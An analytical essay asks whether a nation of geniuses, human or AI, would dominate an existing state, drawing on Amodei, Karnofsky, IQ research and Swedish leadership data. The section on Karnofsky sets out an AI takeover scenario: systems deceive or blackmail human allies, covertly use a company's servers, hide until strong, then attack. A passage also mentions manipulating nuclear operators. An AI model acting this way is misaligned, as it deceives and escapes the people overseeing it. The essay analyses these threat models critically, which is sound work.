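# A Nation of Geniuses Against an Existing State: Does Cognitive Advantage Alone Bring Dominance?

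## What is being compared, and what would count as winning?

A nation of geniuses is a hypothetical country in which every inhabitant matches or exceeds the ablest people alive. Several thought experiments place it beside an existing state, meaning a present-day country with ordinary people, working institutions, industry and armed forces, to explore what would happen. Some people expect the geniuses to invent better weapons and factories and come to dominate. Others expect ability to be one input among many, so that a clever country short of steel, soldiers or allies would lose to a less clever one that has them.

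Economists and writers on rationality were using versions of the idea in the 2000s. It became common in discussions of artificial intelligence after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The phrase sums up his definition of "powerful AI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It can use the same tools as a remote worker, including video, a keyboard and the internet. It can work on its own for hours, days or weeks to complete a task, and asks for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed except where slow software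 or the physical world limits it. The copies can work separately or together, as human colleagues do.

Part of this has already come true. One of Amodei's examples was proving unsolved theorems. In a 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith describes an AI model disproving the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

### The settings

Whether a nation of geniuses would beat an existing state depends on how many people it has, how able they are, how fast they think, what they start with, whether they want the same thing, how long they have, and whether the opponent knows about them. Most versions of the scenario leave at least some of these details unspecified.

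In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines 50 million people, roughly the population of Spain, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Simple multiplication gives 500 million person-years of thinking per calendar year, but 50 million fast thinkers are not equivalent to 500 million at normal speed. Speed helps most when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof, and numbers help with work that people can divide, but neither shortens an experiment that takes a year to run.

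Numbers can also substitute for ability altogether. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky deliberately assumes AI systems with roughly human skills, so the threat comes from how many there are. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. If those copies won, it would be through their numbers and the resources they went on to gather, so we would learn little about whether being cleverer is enough.

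The starting endowment is the land, capital, energy, weapons, records and trade links that a side has when the contest begins. It may well be the setting that matters most. Fifty million geniuses on bare ground would first have to find food, while the same people with Germany's factories and ports would be a great power before they had invented anything. Amodei's 50 million materialize somewhere in the world, and the set-up does not specify which of these two starting points is closer to theirs. A few months later, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) changed this setting. The geniuses, now 100 million of them, belong to an existing nation, which can put 10 million on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and so on. Its opponent is a nation that has no powerful AI or is three years behind. Because the geniuses now have a state's resources, a win for their side would not show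 what they could have done without them.

Unity of purpose varies just as widely. Karnofsky assumes that his AI systems coordinate, because he wants to know what would happen if they did. Amodei leaves the motives of his 50 million geniuses open, anywhere from obedient to alien. In a 2009 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, barbarians attack a country of rationalists, and the whole dispute is over whether the rationalists would fight for one another. In a 2006 Econlib post by the economist Bryan Caplan, there is no war, and a society of geniuses trades with a society of people of average intelligence at best.

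The timing of the conflict can change who wins, even if everything else is fixed. In his 2024 essay, Amodei expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can do at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of those limits later. If he is right, an existing state that attacks in the first month faces a much weaker country than one that waits ten years. But the state can attack early only if it knows that a nation of geniuses has appeared. Amodei's 2026 essay takes the viewpoint of a national security adviser, so the state knows from the start, whereas Karnofsky's AI systems mostly behave well until they see a chance of success.

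| Version | Number | Ability and speed | Starting endowment | Opponent and contest | Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, Econlib, 2006 | A society, no figure | All geniuses, normal speed | Own economy, at first isolated | Less able society; trade | Not at issue |
| Yudkowsky, 2009 | A country, no figure | Highly rational, normal speed | Not specified | Barbarian invaders; war | The point in dispute |
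| Karnofsky, Cold Takes, 2022 | Several hundred million, growing | Roughly human | Computers and the internet | All of humanity; takeover | Complete, by assumption |
| Amodei, 2024 | Millions | Above Nobel winners, 10–100 times human speed | Computers, remote control of equipment | None; 5–10 years of progress | Able to cooperate |
| Amodei, January 2026 | 50 million | Above any Nobel winner or statesman, ten actions to one | Not specified | A major state, forewarned | Open |
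| Amodei, June 2026 | 100 million | Geniuses | An existing nation's | A nation without such AI, or three years behind | Under that nation's direction |

### Why "a nation of IQ 200" has no clear meaning

Popular versions of the question often use an IQ score to set the level of ability. The score rests on the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the shared part general cognitive ability, or *g*. *Pathfinder*, a paper that introduces a short test of *g*, cites a meta-analysis of more than 460 datasets in which the average correlation between diverse tests was about 0.30 and a single general factor accounted for about 40% of the variance. The factor does not depend much on which tests are used. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a 2021 review, two different sets of tests rank people in much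 the same order, though the cause of the overlap is still unknown.

When two abilities correlate at 0.30, a person can be exceptional at one and much closer to average at the other. About one person in 740 scores three standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) above average on a given test. On a second test that correlates with the first at 0.30, the expected score for these people is only 0.9 standard deviations above average. Assuming that everyone in a country excels at everything is therefore a much stronger assumption than that each person excels at something.

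IQ is a ranking. A modern score is 100 plus 15 points for each standard deviation a person is above the average for their age. A score of 130 puts someone in roughly the top 2%, but it does not mean they have 30% more of anything. The ranking is hard to establish at the top because so few people score that high. Pearson's *WISC–V Technical Report 6* (2019), from the publisher of a widely used children's test, reports that only 16 of the 2,200 children used to set the scale had any composite score of 150 or more. RIOT IQ's *What Does an IQ of 165 Mean* notes that the full-scale score on the WAIS-5, a leading adult test, stops at 160.

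An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above average. In *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean*, the psychologist Russell Warne calculates that the bell curve would put about one person in 76 billion there, roughly nine times the number of people alive. The famous scores above 200 come mostly from an older formula that divided a child's mental age by actual age, so a ten-year-old who performed like a twenty-year-old scored 200. The formula makes little sense for adults, since a forty-year-old would have to perform like an eighty-year-old to score 200. Warne concludes that it is meaningless to ask whether 200 is smarter than 160, because no test can distinguish people at those levels. IQ scores are also relative, so if the nation of geniuses wrote its own test and scaled it to its own citizens, their average IQ would be 100.

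The existing state has very able people too. On the bell curve, about one person in 32,000 has an IQ of 160 or more, so a state of 100 million would have roughly 3,000 of them. This number is only an illustration, and the curve is not reliable at such high scores. The contest is between a country where everyone is at that level and a country where a few thousand people are, with millions of others to build, supply and staff what they design.

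Some researchers doubt that ability can rise without limit. François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted in Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, regards intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound. On this view, improving it is like making a ball rounder, and past some point there is little left to improve. This is a conjecture. Smith takes it seriously but thinks machines could still gain enormously from being easy to copy and from handling vast amounts of data. If Chollet is right, an IQ of 10,000 doesn't describe any possible level of intelligence. It is safer to describe the geniuses by their performance, as being as good at chemistry as the best living chemist and as good at command as the best living general.

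### Ability on a test, or success in the world

Describing people by performance brings in a second idea of intelligence, one that is common in AI research. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had gathered more than 70 definitions, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) recounts. From the features these shared, Legg and Hutter, in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), distilled one of their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their paper *Universal Intelligence* (2007) turns the sentence into a formula:

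Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

This definition makes the claim that intelligence brings power almost impossible to disprove, because power over a rival is a goal and the more intelligent side is whichever is better at reaching goals. If the geniuses lost, we would have to conclude that they were less intelligent than we thought, and we would learn nothing about armies or factories.

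Legg and Hutter's definition does not imply that Stalin was more intelligent than Einstein just because rulers of great powers get far more of what they want than physicists do. Their measure puts every agent through the same wide range of environments. Stalin's success came in only one, where he had a party machine to work with, so it is little evidence of how he would have done in thousands of others. But this defense relies on the fact that success in any one environment depends on a person's resources there as well as on ability, and a contest between two countries happens in one environment, with unequal resources.

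The treatment of resources matters for the same reason. Some definitions describe intelligence as making the best use of limited resources, including time. *Universal Intelligence* rejects that addition as "either superfluous, or wrong", because only performance counts. This is reasonable for ranking machines but awkward for comparing two countries, since a rich country can perform well by spending more. Chollet's conversion ratio suits the problem better because it separates a side's output from its inputs.

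Amodei's usage moves between the two ideas. A footnote in the 2024 essay defines intelligence as general problem-solving ability, including reasoning, learning, planning and creativity, which is close to what tests try to measure. By January 2026 Amodei describes the 50 million as also more capable than any statesman. A statesman's capability depends partly on being believed and obeyed, and it is far from obvious that better reasoning is enough to bring that about. Assuming from the outset that the 50 million have this capability would assume part of the conclusion. The claim is therefore only worth testing for a narrower cognitive advantage, meaning superiority in learning, reasoning, planning and invention, apart from any lead in wealth, numbers or arms.

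### Four outcomes

People who disagree about whether the geniuses would win often mean different things by winning. The easiest victory is survival, in which the nation of geniuses stays independent. The existing state has to attack, and the geniuses only need to make its losses from conquest outweigh the gains.

The next possible measure of winning is output per head. Producing more per head would make the geniuses rich, but it need not worry other countries. Luxembourg produces more per head than France or Germany, and its army is not a threat to either.

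Producing more in total is harder, because total output also depends on population. For example, 50 million geniuses facing a state of 350 million would have to produce more than seven times as much per person. Total output matters in a long war, where both sides have to keep replacing what they lose.

The hardest of the four outcomes is dominance, the ability to impose terms on an opponent that resists. Greater output does not guarantee it. The United States outproduces North Korea many times over and has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Greater output is not strictly necessary either, and the boldest arguments for the geniuses rely on this. In these arguments, a small country with a sufficiently advanced weapon achieves dominance without first outproducing its opponent. Amodei has something similar in mind when he compares a nation with powerful AI to Second World War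 marines facing medieval swordsmen, although his nation also has an economy behind it.

Karnofsky's Cold Takes uses a still more demanding definition of defeat, in which everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained even if the whole world resisted together. A lead that large is a decisive strategic advantage, enough to beat all opponents combined. A country could dominate any single neighbour with a much smaller lead. Caplan's result, by contrast, concerns how much two societies produce when they trade peacefully, and it would hold even if the geniuses could not defend their own border.

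## Why might a nation of exceptionally able people be expected to win?

People who expect the geniuses to win usually mean that they would achieve dominance, the hardest of these outcomes to reach. Amodei made this case in two 2026 essays. The January essay warns about a country of geniuses that might act on its own behalf, and the June essay advises democracies on how to be the side that has such a country.

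### Amodei's two versions

In the January essay, Amodei thinks a country of 50 million geniuses would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. He lists what he would worry about as the national security adviser of a major state when the country appeared. It might be hostile, and might dominate the world with better weapons, hacking, propaganda or manufacturing. If its people simply follow instructions, terrorists could use them as mercenaries, or a dictator who controlled the whole country could use it to overpower everyone else. Even a peaceful country could cause mass unemployment abroad and change the world so fast that other states became unstable.

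Unemployment and instability would hurt the existing state without putting anyone else in command of it, so the argument for dominance has to rest on the military and political worries. Amodei supports these by noting that people once feared Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might take over the world, and argues that a much smarter country should be able to do at least as much. But neither country succeeded, and people feared them largely for their huge armies and heavy industry, so the precedent is weak evidence of what intelligence would add.

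He also imagines one country's military having all the geniuses, and compares its rivals to mice at war with humans. The comparison illustrates dominance, since mice cannot impose terms on people, but mice have largely survived human efforts to get rid of them.

In June, Amodei assigns 10 million geniuses each to strategy, drone making, weapons research, intelligence and general science, which leaves half of the 100 million for everything else. The strategists alone would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by about five to one. Amodei expects AI on this scale to be the main source of any nation's military and economic power. He thinks his comparison of Marines with swordsmen could hold even against an opponent whose AI is only three years behind.

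Taken literally, this packs about five centuries of military progress into three years. Amodei's 2024 essay made a less extreme prediction, that AI might speed up biology about tenfold. At that rate, three years would bring thirty years of progress in weapons. That could still be enough, because an army from 1945 would have radar, jet aircraft and atomic bombs against the biplanes of 1915. The bigger problem is that the Marines had ships, ammunition and the world's largest economy behind them. Without resupply, they would soon have run out of ammunition and had to fight the swordsmen with bayonets. The geniuses in the June essay have an existing nation to supply them, but geniuses starting on bare ground would not.

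The military scholar Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade or less, and to disrupt strategy and war immediately and totally. He expects faster disruption than Amodei, who thinks other inputs will limit what intelligence can do at first.

### Attackers on another planet

Karnofsky argues that a large population could threaten us even if its members weren't geniuses. In Cold Takes, he imagines a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down our civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about a large population of AI systems with similar skills and no bodies.

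He thinks ordinary human ability is enough, because anything that can plan and develop technology as well as we can becomes dangerous once it outnumbers us and has more resources. AI systems could gain both numbers and resources through a feedback loop. Each copy might earn as much as a well-paid scientist, programmer or trader, and the money would pay for computers to run more copies. Some copies would look for ways to use less computing power, so that the same machines could run more of them.

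In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says that the entire case for extreme concern holds even if AI is never smarter than a human. This avoids the common objection that extra intelligence brings diminishing gains because the world is too unpredictable for brilliant plans. Karnofsky also reminds listeners that he is married to Anthropic's president. He and Amodei both have ties to the company, which benefits when people believe AI is powerful.

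Karnofsky's argument works much less well for a nation of human geniuses, because his AI systems make up for ordinary ability with numbers. A computer can copy a program in minutes, but raising an adult takes about twenty years. The rest of the world would outnumber 50 million people by about 160 to one, and the geniuses could do little to change that for a generation, so they would have to make up for their small numbers with ability.

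The other planet also gives the attackers a home that nobody can reach. AI systems, however, run on servers that people can switch off, as Karnofsky acknowledges. He describes how they might get a safe base. They could recruit human allies through promises, deception or blackmail, and the allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Or the AI systems could convince a company that they were working for it while using its servers for themselves. They would then use the base to earn money, build factories and develop weapons until governments hesitated to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. They would go on the offensive only after that, with AI systems elsewhere joining in.

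All of this depends on staying hidden, or at least looking harmless, for long enough. That would be much harder for a country of 50 million people.

### The argument in steps

Neither Amodei nor Karnofsky sets out the argument as a list of premises, but what they share comes to roughly this:

1. Greater ability, or a greater number of able minds, speeds up research.
2. Faster research yields better weapons and more production.
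3. The nation organizes these into force it can use.
4. Its lead grows faster than rivals can copy it or interrupt it.
5. Therefore, the nation achieves dominance.

Ability speeds up research that lacks good ideas but has enough data to test them. This premise is the one least weakened if the nation starts with nothing, because people can do mathematics without equipment. Exceptionally able people might also need fewer experiments than we do. Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. The stars begin to flicker in a code that carries a series of pictures from outside our universe, sent ten years apart. By the fifth picture, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

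Yudkowsky argues that human scientists learn far less from their data than they could. In theory, a yes-or-no observation rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities on average, so 20 ideal observations could pick out one possibility in a million. Real research falls far short of that limit, so cleverer people could do much better. But the limit only concerns how much information the data contains. Working out what the data means takes time, and the physicists in Yudkowsky's story have ten years for each picture.

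Turning research into weapons and production takes laboratories, factories, energy and materials, so a nation that starts without them can't do it until it gets them. Amodei's own policy advice relies on a shortage of this kind. In January he called chips and the tools for making them the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and urged democracies not to sell them to China. He expects China to need many years to build its own chip industry, however determined it is. He is therefore counting on a lack of equipment to hold back a country with a great many talented engineers. A nation of geniuses might catch up faster, but it would face the same shortage.

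An internet connection would put a nation that owns nothing in a much better position, because its people could sell their work abroad. If 50 million people each earned $100,000 a year from foreign clients, they would bring in $5 trillion, roughly five times US military spending. But so many new workers would push down the price of what they sold. They would also need foreign banks to pay them and foreign suppliers to ship them machinery, and a hostile state could try to stop both.

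Organizing all this into usable force requires trained people, a chain of command and a willingness to change old habits. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a think-tank study of competition between the United States and China, concludes that building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks) would not automatically bring dominance. A state would still have to apply it to tasks that matter, at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes prove unworkable. One habit that would have to change is the US military's staff system, which is still based on a Napoleonic model some 200 years old. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that this system is too slow for AI that works in milliseconds and recommends smaller staffs built around AI.

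Automated weapons could reduce the nation's need for the trust and discipline that hold a human army together. Amodei fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else to carry out their orders. Geniuses who started with only bare land could plan such an army in detail, but they would have nothing to equip it with.

A growing lead requires the geniuses to improve faster than their rivals can imitate them, and to survive long enough for this to matter. Amodei expects this for AI because each generation of systems can help design and train the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and was calling for developers to slow down. Human geniuses would have a weaker version of this loop, because they could build better tools but couldn't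 redesign their own brains every few months.

Imitation is easier than the comparison with Marines suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is about 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American ones closely. They can, for example, train on the output of American models or use efficiency gains that American companies have already proved. By this estimate, following has cut the gap roughly in half, and even the larger gap is far less than three years.

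A short lead might still be enough if progress is fast. Suppose a rival always stays six months behind. If research output doubles every year, the leader produces about 1.4 times as much as the rival, but if it doubles every three months, the leader produces four times as much. Nobody knows how large the gap has to be. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

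If the nation starts with nothing, this premise is the weakest, because the existing state can stop the geniuses before they have any weapons. The AI systems in Karnofsky's scenario try to get through this period by hiding and by finding allies who already have resources.

Even if all four premises are true, dominance doesn't quite follow. An opponent with nuclear weapons can threaten to do an attacker more harm than victory is worth. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate nuclear weapons operators, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An attacker might also bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones. Amodei admits that these methods may not be feasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on deterrence. That is a good reason for a government to take precautions, but predicting that the geniuses would win requires evidence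 that at least one of these methods works.

### Invention, operations and persuasion

The numbered argument mostly describes winning by invention. Amodei's main example is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones. The geniuses would make them more maneuverable, harder to jam and quicker to manufacture, until the other side's drones were no match for them. Winning this way requires every premise to hold, including the one about factories.

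A side can also win through better operations, which means using what it already has more skillfully. It can plan faster, supply its troops more reliably, learn more about the enemy and break into the enemy's computers. According to CSIS, AI is already shortening military decisions from days to minutes. For example, if one army revises its plans every hour and its enemy does so once a day, the faster army can shell an assembly area before the enemy has ordered its troops to leave, even with guns that are no better. A hacker could do similar damage by sending the enemy's fuel to the wrong depots. AI has advanced most visibly on this route. In June, Amodei wrote that the Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Hacking needs very few factories, but it needs an opponent that relies on computers, and someone still has to exploit the confusion.

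Persuasion needs even less equipment. Amodei suggests that a country of geniuses could act as a "virtual Bismarck", advising a government on diplomacy and strategy. In 1870 Bismarck published an edited telegram that made a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador sound like an exchange of insults. France declared war within a week and fought without allies, while the south German states joined Prussia. Bismarck had provoked the war, but Prussia still needed a very good army to win it. Amodei also raises the possibility of taking over a country with surveillance and propaganda alone, which would leave no clear moment when a nuclear response made sense.

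Having several routes helps the geniuses, because they only need one to work. For example, if three routes each had a 30% chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since a government that catches the geniuses bribing its officials is likely to check its computers too.

The routes can also build on one another, which may be the best hope for a side that starts with nothing. In the rest of Yudkowsky's story, the humans discover that the pictures come from slow, rather dim aliens whose computer is simulating our universe. They pretend to be stupid and talk the aliens into giving them internet access. Then they hack the aliens' network, study their physics papers and design molecular machines. Finally, they use stolen money to pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail,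 and the machines assemble themselves.

This takes three days in the aliens' time, but the humans have had half a billion years to plan and carry it out, a speed advantage of about 60 billion to one. At the ten to one in Amodei's January essay, the geniuses would have a month for every three days.

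## Does higher ability give people and nations more power?

The people who run countries score well above average in ability, but they are mostly not the ablest people there, so ability alone does not bring power. Countries whose people do well on tests tend to be richer, by far more than the link between individuals' scores and earnings would suggest. It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from ability, because rich countries also have better schools, food and medicine, all of which can raise test scores.

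### Authority and trust

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks that people who worry about superintelligent AI often mistake intelligence for power. He argues that if intelligence means skill with abstract ideas rather than success at reaching goals, the most powerful people don't have the most of it: "The physicists are not running the world." He suspects that extreme power may correlate more with height than with this kind of intelligence.

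Patel blames games such as Go and Diplomacy for some of the confusion about whether ability brings power, because their designers meant them to reward little besides strategic reasoning. Outside games, power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. An American president has power because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and would have none alone on a desert island, despite being just as intelligent.

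Readers on the Dwarkesh Podcast website replied that a trait can matter a great deal without being the only thing that matters. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another thought that humans are so close in ability that they have to rely on one another, and that a much wider gap, like the one between people and lions, might work differently. A third doubted Patel's distinction between outthinking rivals and outcompeting them, because Amazon outcompetes other shops partly by thinking very hard about its supply chain. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a longer reply to Patel argued that human leaders are powerful because somebody has to direct people with different abilities, and that thousands of nearly identical AI copies with the same goals could cooperate without such direction.

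The reader who asked about an IQ of 70 is surely right, but the example only shows that a president needs some minimum ability. The comparison with lions fits a future AI better than human geniuses. The geniuses may be no more able than the ablest people alive, some of whom the existing state already has. The point about copies doesn't apply to human geniuses either, because 50 million people would not all want the same thing.

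Patel's argument also weakens the case for some routes to victory more than others. A nation of geniuses would have its own government and could build drones without the trust of anyone in the existing state. But to win by persuasion, it would need authority and trust inside that state, where its people would start out as foreigners.

### What Swedish leaders scored at 18

Sweden is a good place to check how able powerful people are, because for decades its army examined nearly every young man at about 18, and researchers can link the results to later careers. A written test measured reasoning, verbal, spatial and technical ability. A psychologist also interviewed the conscripts and rated qualities such as emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility.

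*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) used the records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above 10 billion kronor, or about $1.3 billion) had a higher cognitive score than 83% of the population, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Fewer than one in five of these large-company executives had a cognitive score in the top 5%. They stood out more for their interview ratings, where the median executive scored higher than 92% of the population. The median executive was also taller than 74% of the population.

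Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait counted toward becoming a chief executive. The interview rating got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By this measure Patel is wrong about height, at least for Swedish business, since moving up the ranking in cognitive ability counts for more than twice as much as moving up equally far in height. Still, one extra centimeter of height went with the same improvement in a man's chances as 0.91 IQ points, so a candidate who was ten centimeters taller could score nine points lower and have about the same chance.

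With the three traits combined, the median large-company chief executive ranked above 95% of the population, but more than 60,000 men had a better combination. Many became doctors or engineers and perhaps never wanted to run a company, but about 18,000 went into management, and 3,610 of those were running smaller firms. For every man running a large company, more than a hundred in lower management had better traits than the typical large-company chief. The traits also accounted for only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company chiefs received. Adams and colleagues conclude that a good mix of traits may be necessary for reaching the top but isn't sufficient.

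Politicians are similar. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) studied everyone who ran for Sweden's parliament or municipal councils between 1982 and 2010. More than 200,000 people ran, and about 50,000 won a seat. The army's test scores cover the men among them born from 1951 to 1980. On the cognitive test, the average mayor scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, which is higher than about 75% of men if scores follow a bell curve. The average member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above, higher than about 80% of men.

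Scores rose at every step of a political career, from losing candidates to councilors, mayors and members of parliament. Family background explains only part of this, because elected politicians outscored their own siblings on the cognitive test by 70% as much as they outscored the population. Swedish politics selects for ability, but Dal Bó and colleagues show that it doesn't select the highest scorers by comparing politicians with other elite occupations in 2011. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and the average man gets a little over 5.

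| Swedish men, 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| University economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Municipal councilors | 5.9 | 5.8 |

The economists have some of the highest cognitive scores in the table and nearly the lowest leadership scores. The leadership score isn't a pure measure of character, because only men with an average or better cognitive score got the leadership interview, and the psychologist saw their test results beforehand. Even so, the two scores correlate at only 0.34.

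### Why the ablest seldom reach the top

When a job depends on several traits, the person who gets it will usually be good at all of them without being the best at any. Suppose success depends equally on ten unrelated things, including reasoning ability, stamina, ambition, charm, contacts and luck. A person whose total is in the top thousandth would, on average, be only about one standard deviation above the mean in each, which is better than 84% of people. The Swedish chief executives' score was very close to this.

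Someone four standard deviations above the mean in reasoning (an IQ of 160) and average in the other nine would have a total only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean. That is in the top tenth but far from the top thousandth. Moderately high ability is also far more common than extreme ability, so most people who happen to have everything else will come from the larger group.

Earnings may follow the same pattern. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found a strong link between test scores and wages among 59,000 Swedish men, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the people just below them. Fortune (2023) reports that the researchers think family resources or luck probably explain extreme success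 better than ability does. But the plateau may be specific to Sweden. *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) found none in Finland or Norway, where average ability kept rising with earnings.

All of this is weaker evidence against a nation of geniuses gaining power than it seems. Sweden has only one prime minister at a time, so if every Swede became more able, the competition for the job would stay much the same. Sweden might still become richer or better armed. The Dwarkesh Podcast gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had a great many people like him, and Dwarkesh Patel thinks they helped it outcompete other countries and build an empire. An invention can therefore make a country much stronger while giving its inventor very little power, and only evidence about countries can show how common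 this is.

### A point of IQ in a person and in a country

The economist Garett Jones has argued for years that ability does more for countries than for individuals. Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, reports that a person who scores 15 IQ points higher than a compatriot earns about 15% more, and perhaps less. The figure is similar in rich and poor countries, and in rural Pakistan it was 13%. But a country whose average score is 15 points higher than another's produces about 150% more per worker. The World Economic Forum's *Why your nation’s IQ matters more than your own* associates each additional IQ point with about 1% more income within a country and about 6% more across countries. This is consistent with Jones's figures, since fifteen successive increases of 6% come to about 140%.

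Jones and Schneider (2010), in *IQ in the Production Function*, found that among immigrants in the United States, each extra point in the average score of their home country predicted 1% higher wages. People who move therefore seem to take about 1% per point with them, while the other 5% comes from whatever makes workers in the home country more productive. Jones and Schneider calculate that the part people carry with them explains only about one-sixth of the world's income inequality. These figures are rough because immigrants aren't a random sample of their compatriots.

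Jones thinks much of the remaining 5% consists of benefits that able people bring to those around them, and suggests four ways this could happen. Able people tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for machinery and buildings. They cooperate more in repeated games, which may help keep institutions honest. They are more likely to support free markets and trade, which Jones thinks create wealth. They can also make complicated products that a single mistake would ruin.

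Economists call the last of these the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a product needs 100 steps that all have to go right, and workers get each step right 99% of the time, about 37% of the products work. If they get each step right 99.9% of the time, about 90% do. Improving each step by less than one percentage point makes the factory about two and a half times as productive.

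This could also explain why wages within a country differ so little. Econlib describes a model by Jones that divides the economy into an O-ring sector and a "foolproof" sector, where mistakes matter less. The productivity of the best workers in the O-ring sector sets the country's average wage. A worker of modest ability would then earn much more among able people than among people of similar ability.

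If Jones is right, a nation of geniuses would be much stronger than its people's individual talents suggest. The few thousand geniuses in an existing state have to work with ordinary colleagues and live under policies that ordinary voters choose, while in a nation of geniuses every colleague and voter would be a genius. Of Jones's four mechanisms, patience would probably take the longest to help, since even very thrifty people need years to build up capital from nothing.

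### Does ability cause the wealth?

Scott Alexander likes Jones's idea but doubts that Jones has proved it. In his Slate Star Codex review of Jones's book *Hive Mind*, Alexander suggests that there may be no paradox. One person's income depends on many accidents and choices, such as a preference for painting over banking, and these cancel out in an average of millions of people. The link between ability and income would then be clearer among countries than among individuals, even if ability gave countries no extra benefit.

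Averaging can explain why the pattern among countries is clearer but not why it is steeper. Personal choices scatter incomes above and below the line, but they don't usually change its slope, and the difference between 1% and 6% is a difference in slope. Another of Alexander's figures is a stronger objection to Jones. In the United States, people with an IQ of about 120 have nearly four times the average income of people with an IQ of about 80. That is about 3.5% per point, which would make the figure for countries less than twice the figure for individuals, instead of six times. The 3.5% includes everything that tends to accompany a high score, such as a longer education, but the 6% for countries includes things of that kind too.

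Alexander's main complaint is that wealth may cause high IQ scores, and Jones's own evidence shows how this could happen. Average scores have risen by two or three points a decade in developed countries. If development causes this rise, a country that started developing 50 to 75 years later than its neighbor could be 15 points behind for that reason alone. In the Visayas region of the Philippines, lead in children's blood may be lowering the average child's score by about 15 points in one study, and shortages of iodine and iron do damage elsewhere. In an early paper, Jones presented evidence that wealth's effect on scores explains little of the link between them, but Alexander still thought the book left a huge gap here.

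Whether ability produces wealth or wealth produces ability matters a great deal here, because the geniuses would start with very high ability but without the wealth that usually accompanies it. If countries score higher because they are richer, the correlation between scores and wealth gives no reason to expect high ability to make the geniuses rich.

Jones found that the scores of a country's top 5% predicted secure property rights better than its average score did, and concluded that top performers probably matter more for the economy than average ones. An existing state of 350 million people has 17.5 million people in its top 5%. They wouldn't be as able as the geniuses, but if a country mainly needs a capable elite, the existing state already has a large one.

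### Bad data

The IQ figures for countries come mostly from a database that the psychologist Richard Lynn and a colleague first published in 2002. Sear (2023), in *The persistence of eugenics in mainstream journals highlights major gaps*, describes how poor the data are. The figure for Angola comes from 19 people, and the one for Eritrea entirely from children in orphanages. The average for sub-Saharan Africa is 70, which would mean that a large share of the population had trouble living without help. Researchers who reviewed the African studies found higher scores in those Lynn had left out than in those he had used. Sear adds that every test relies on cultural assumptions and puts people with little schooling at a disadvantage, so no single measure can rank the intelligence of all countries. Lynn also used the data to argue for a genetic ranking of races, which the data can't support.

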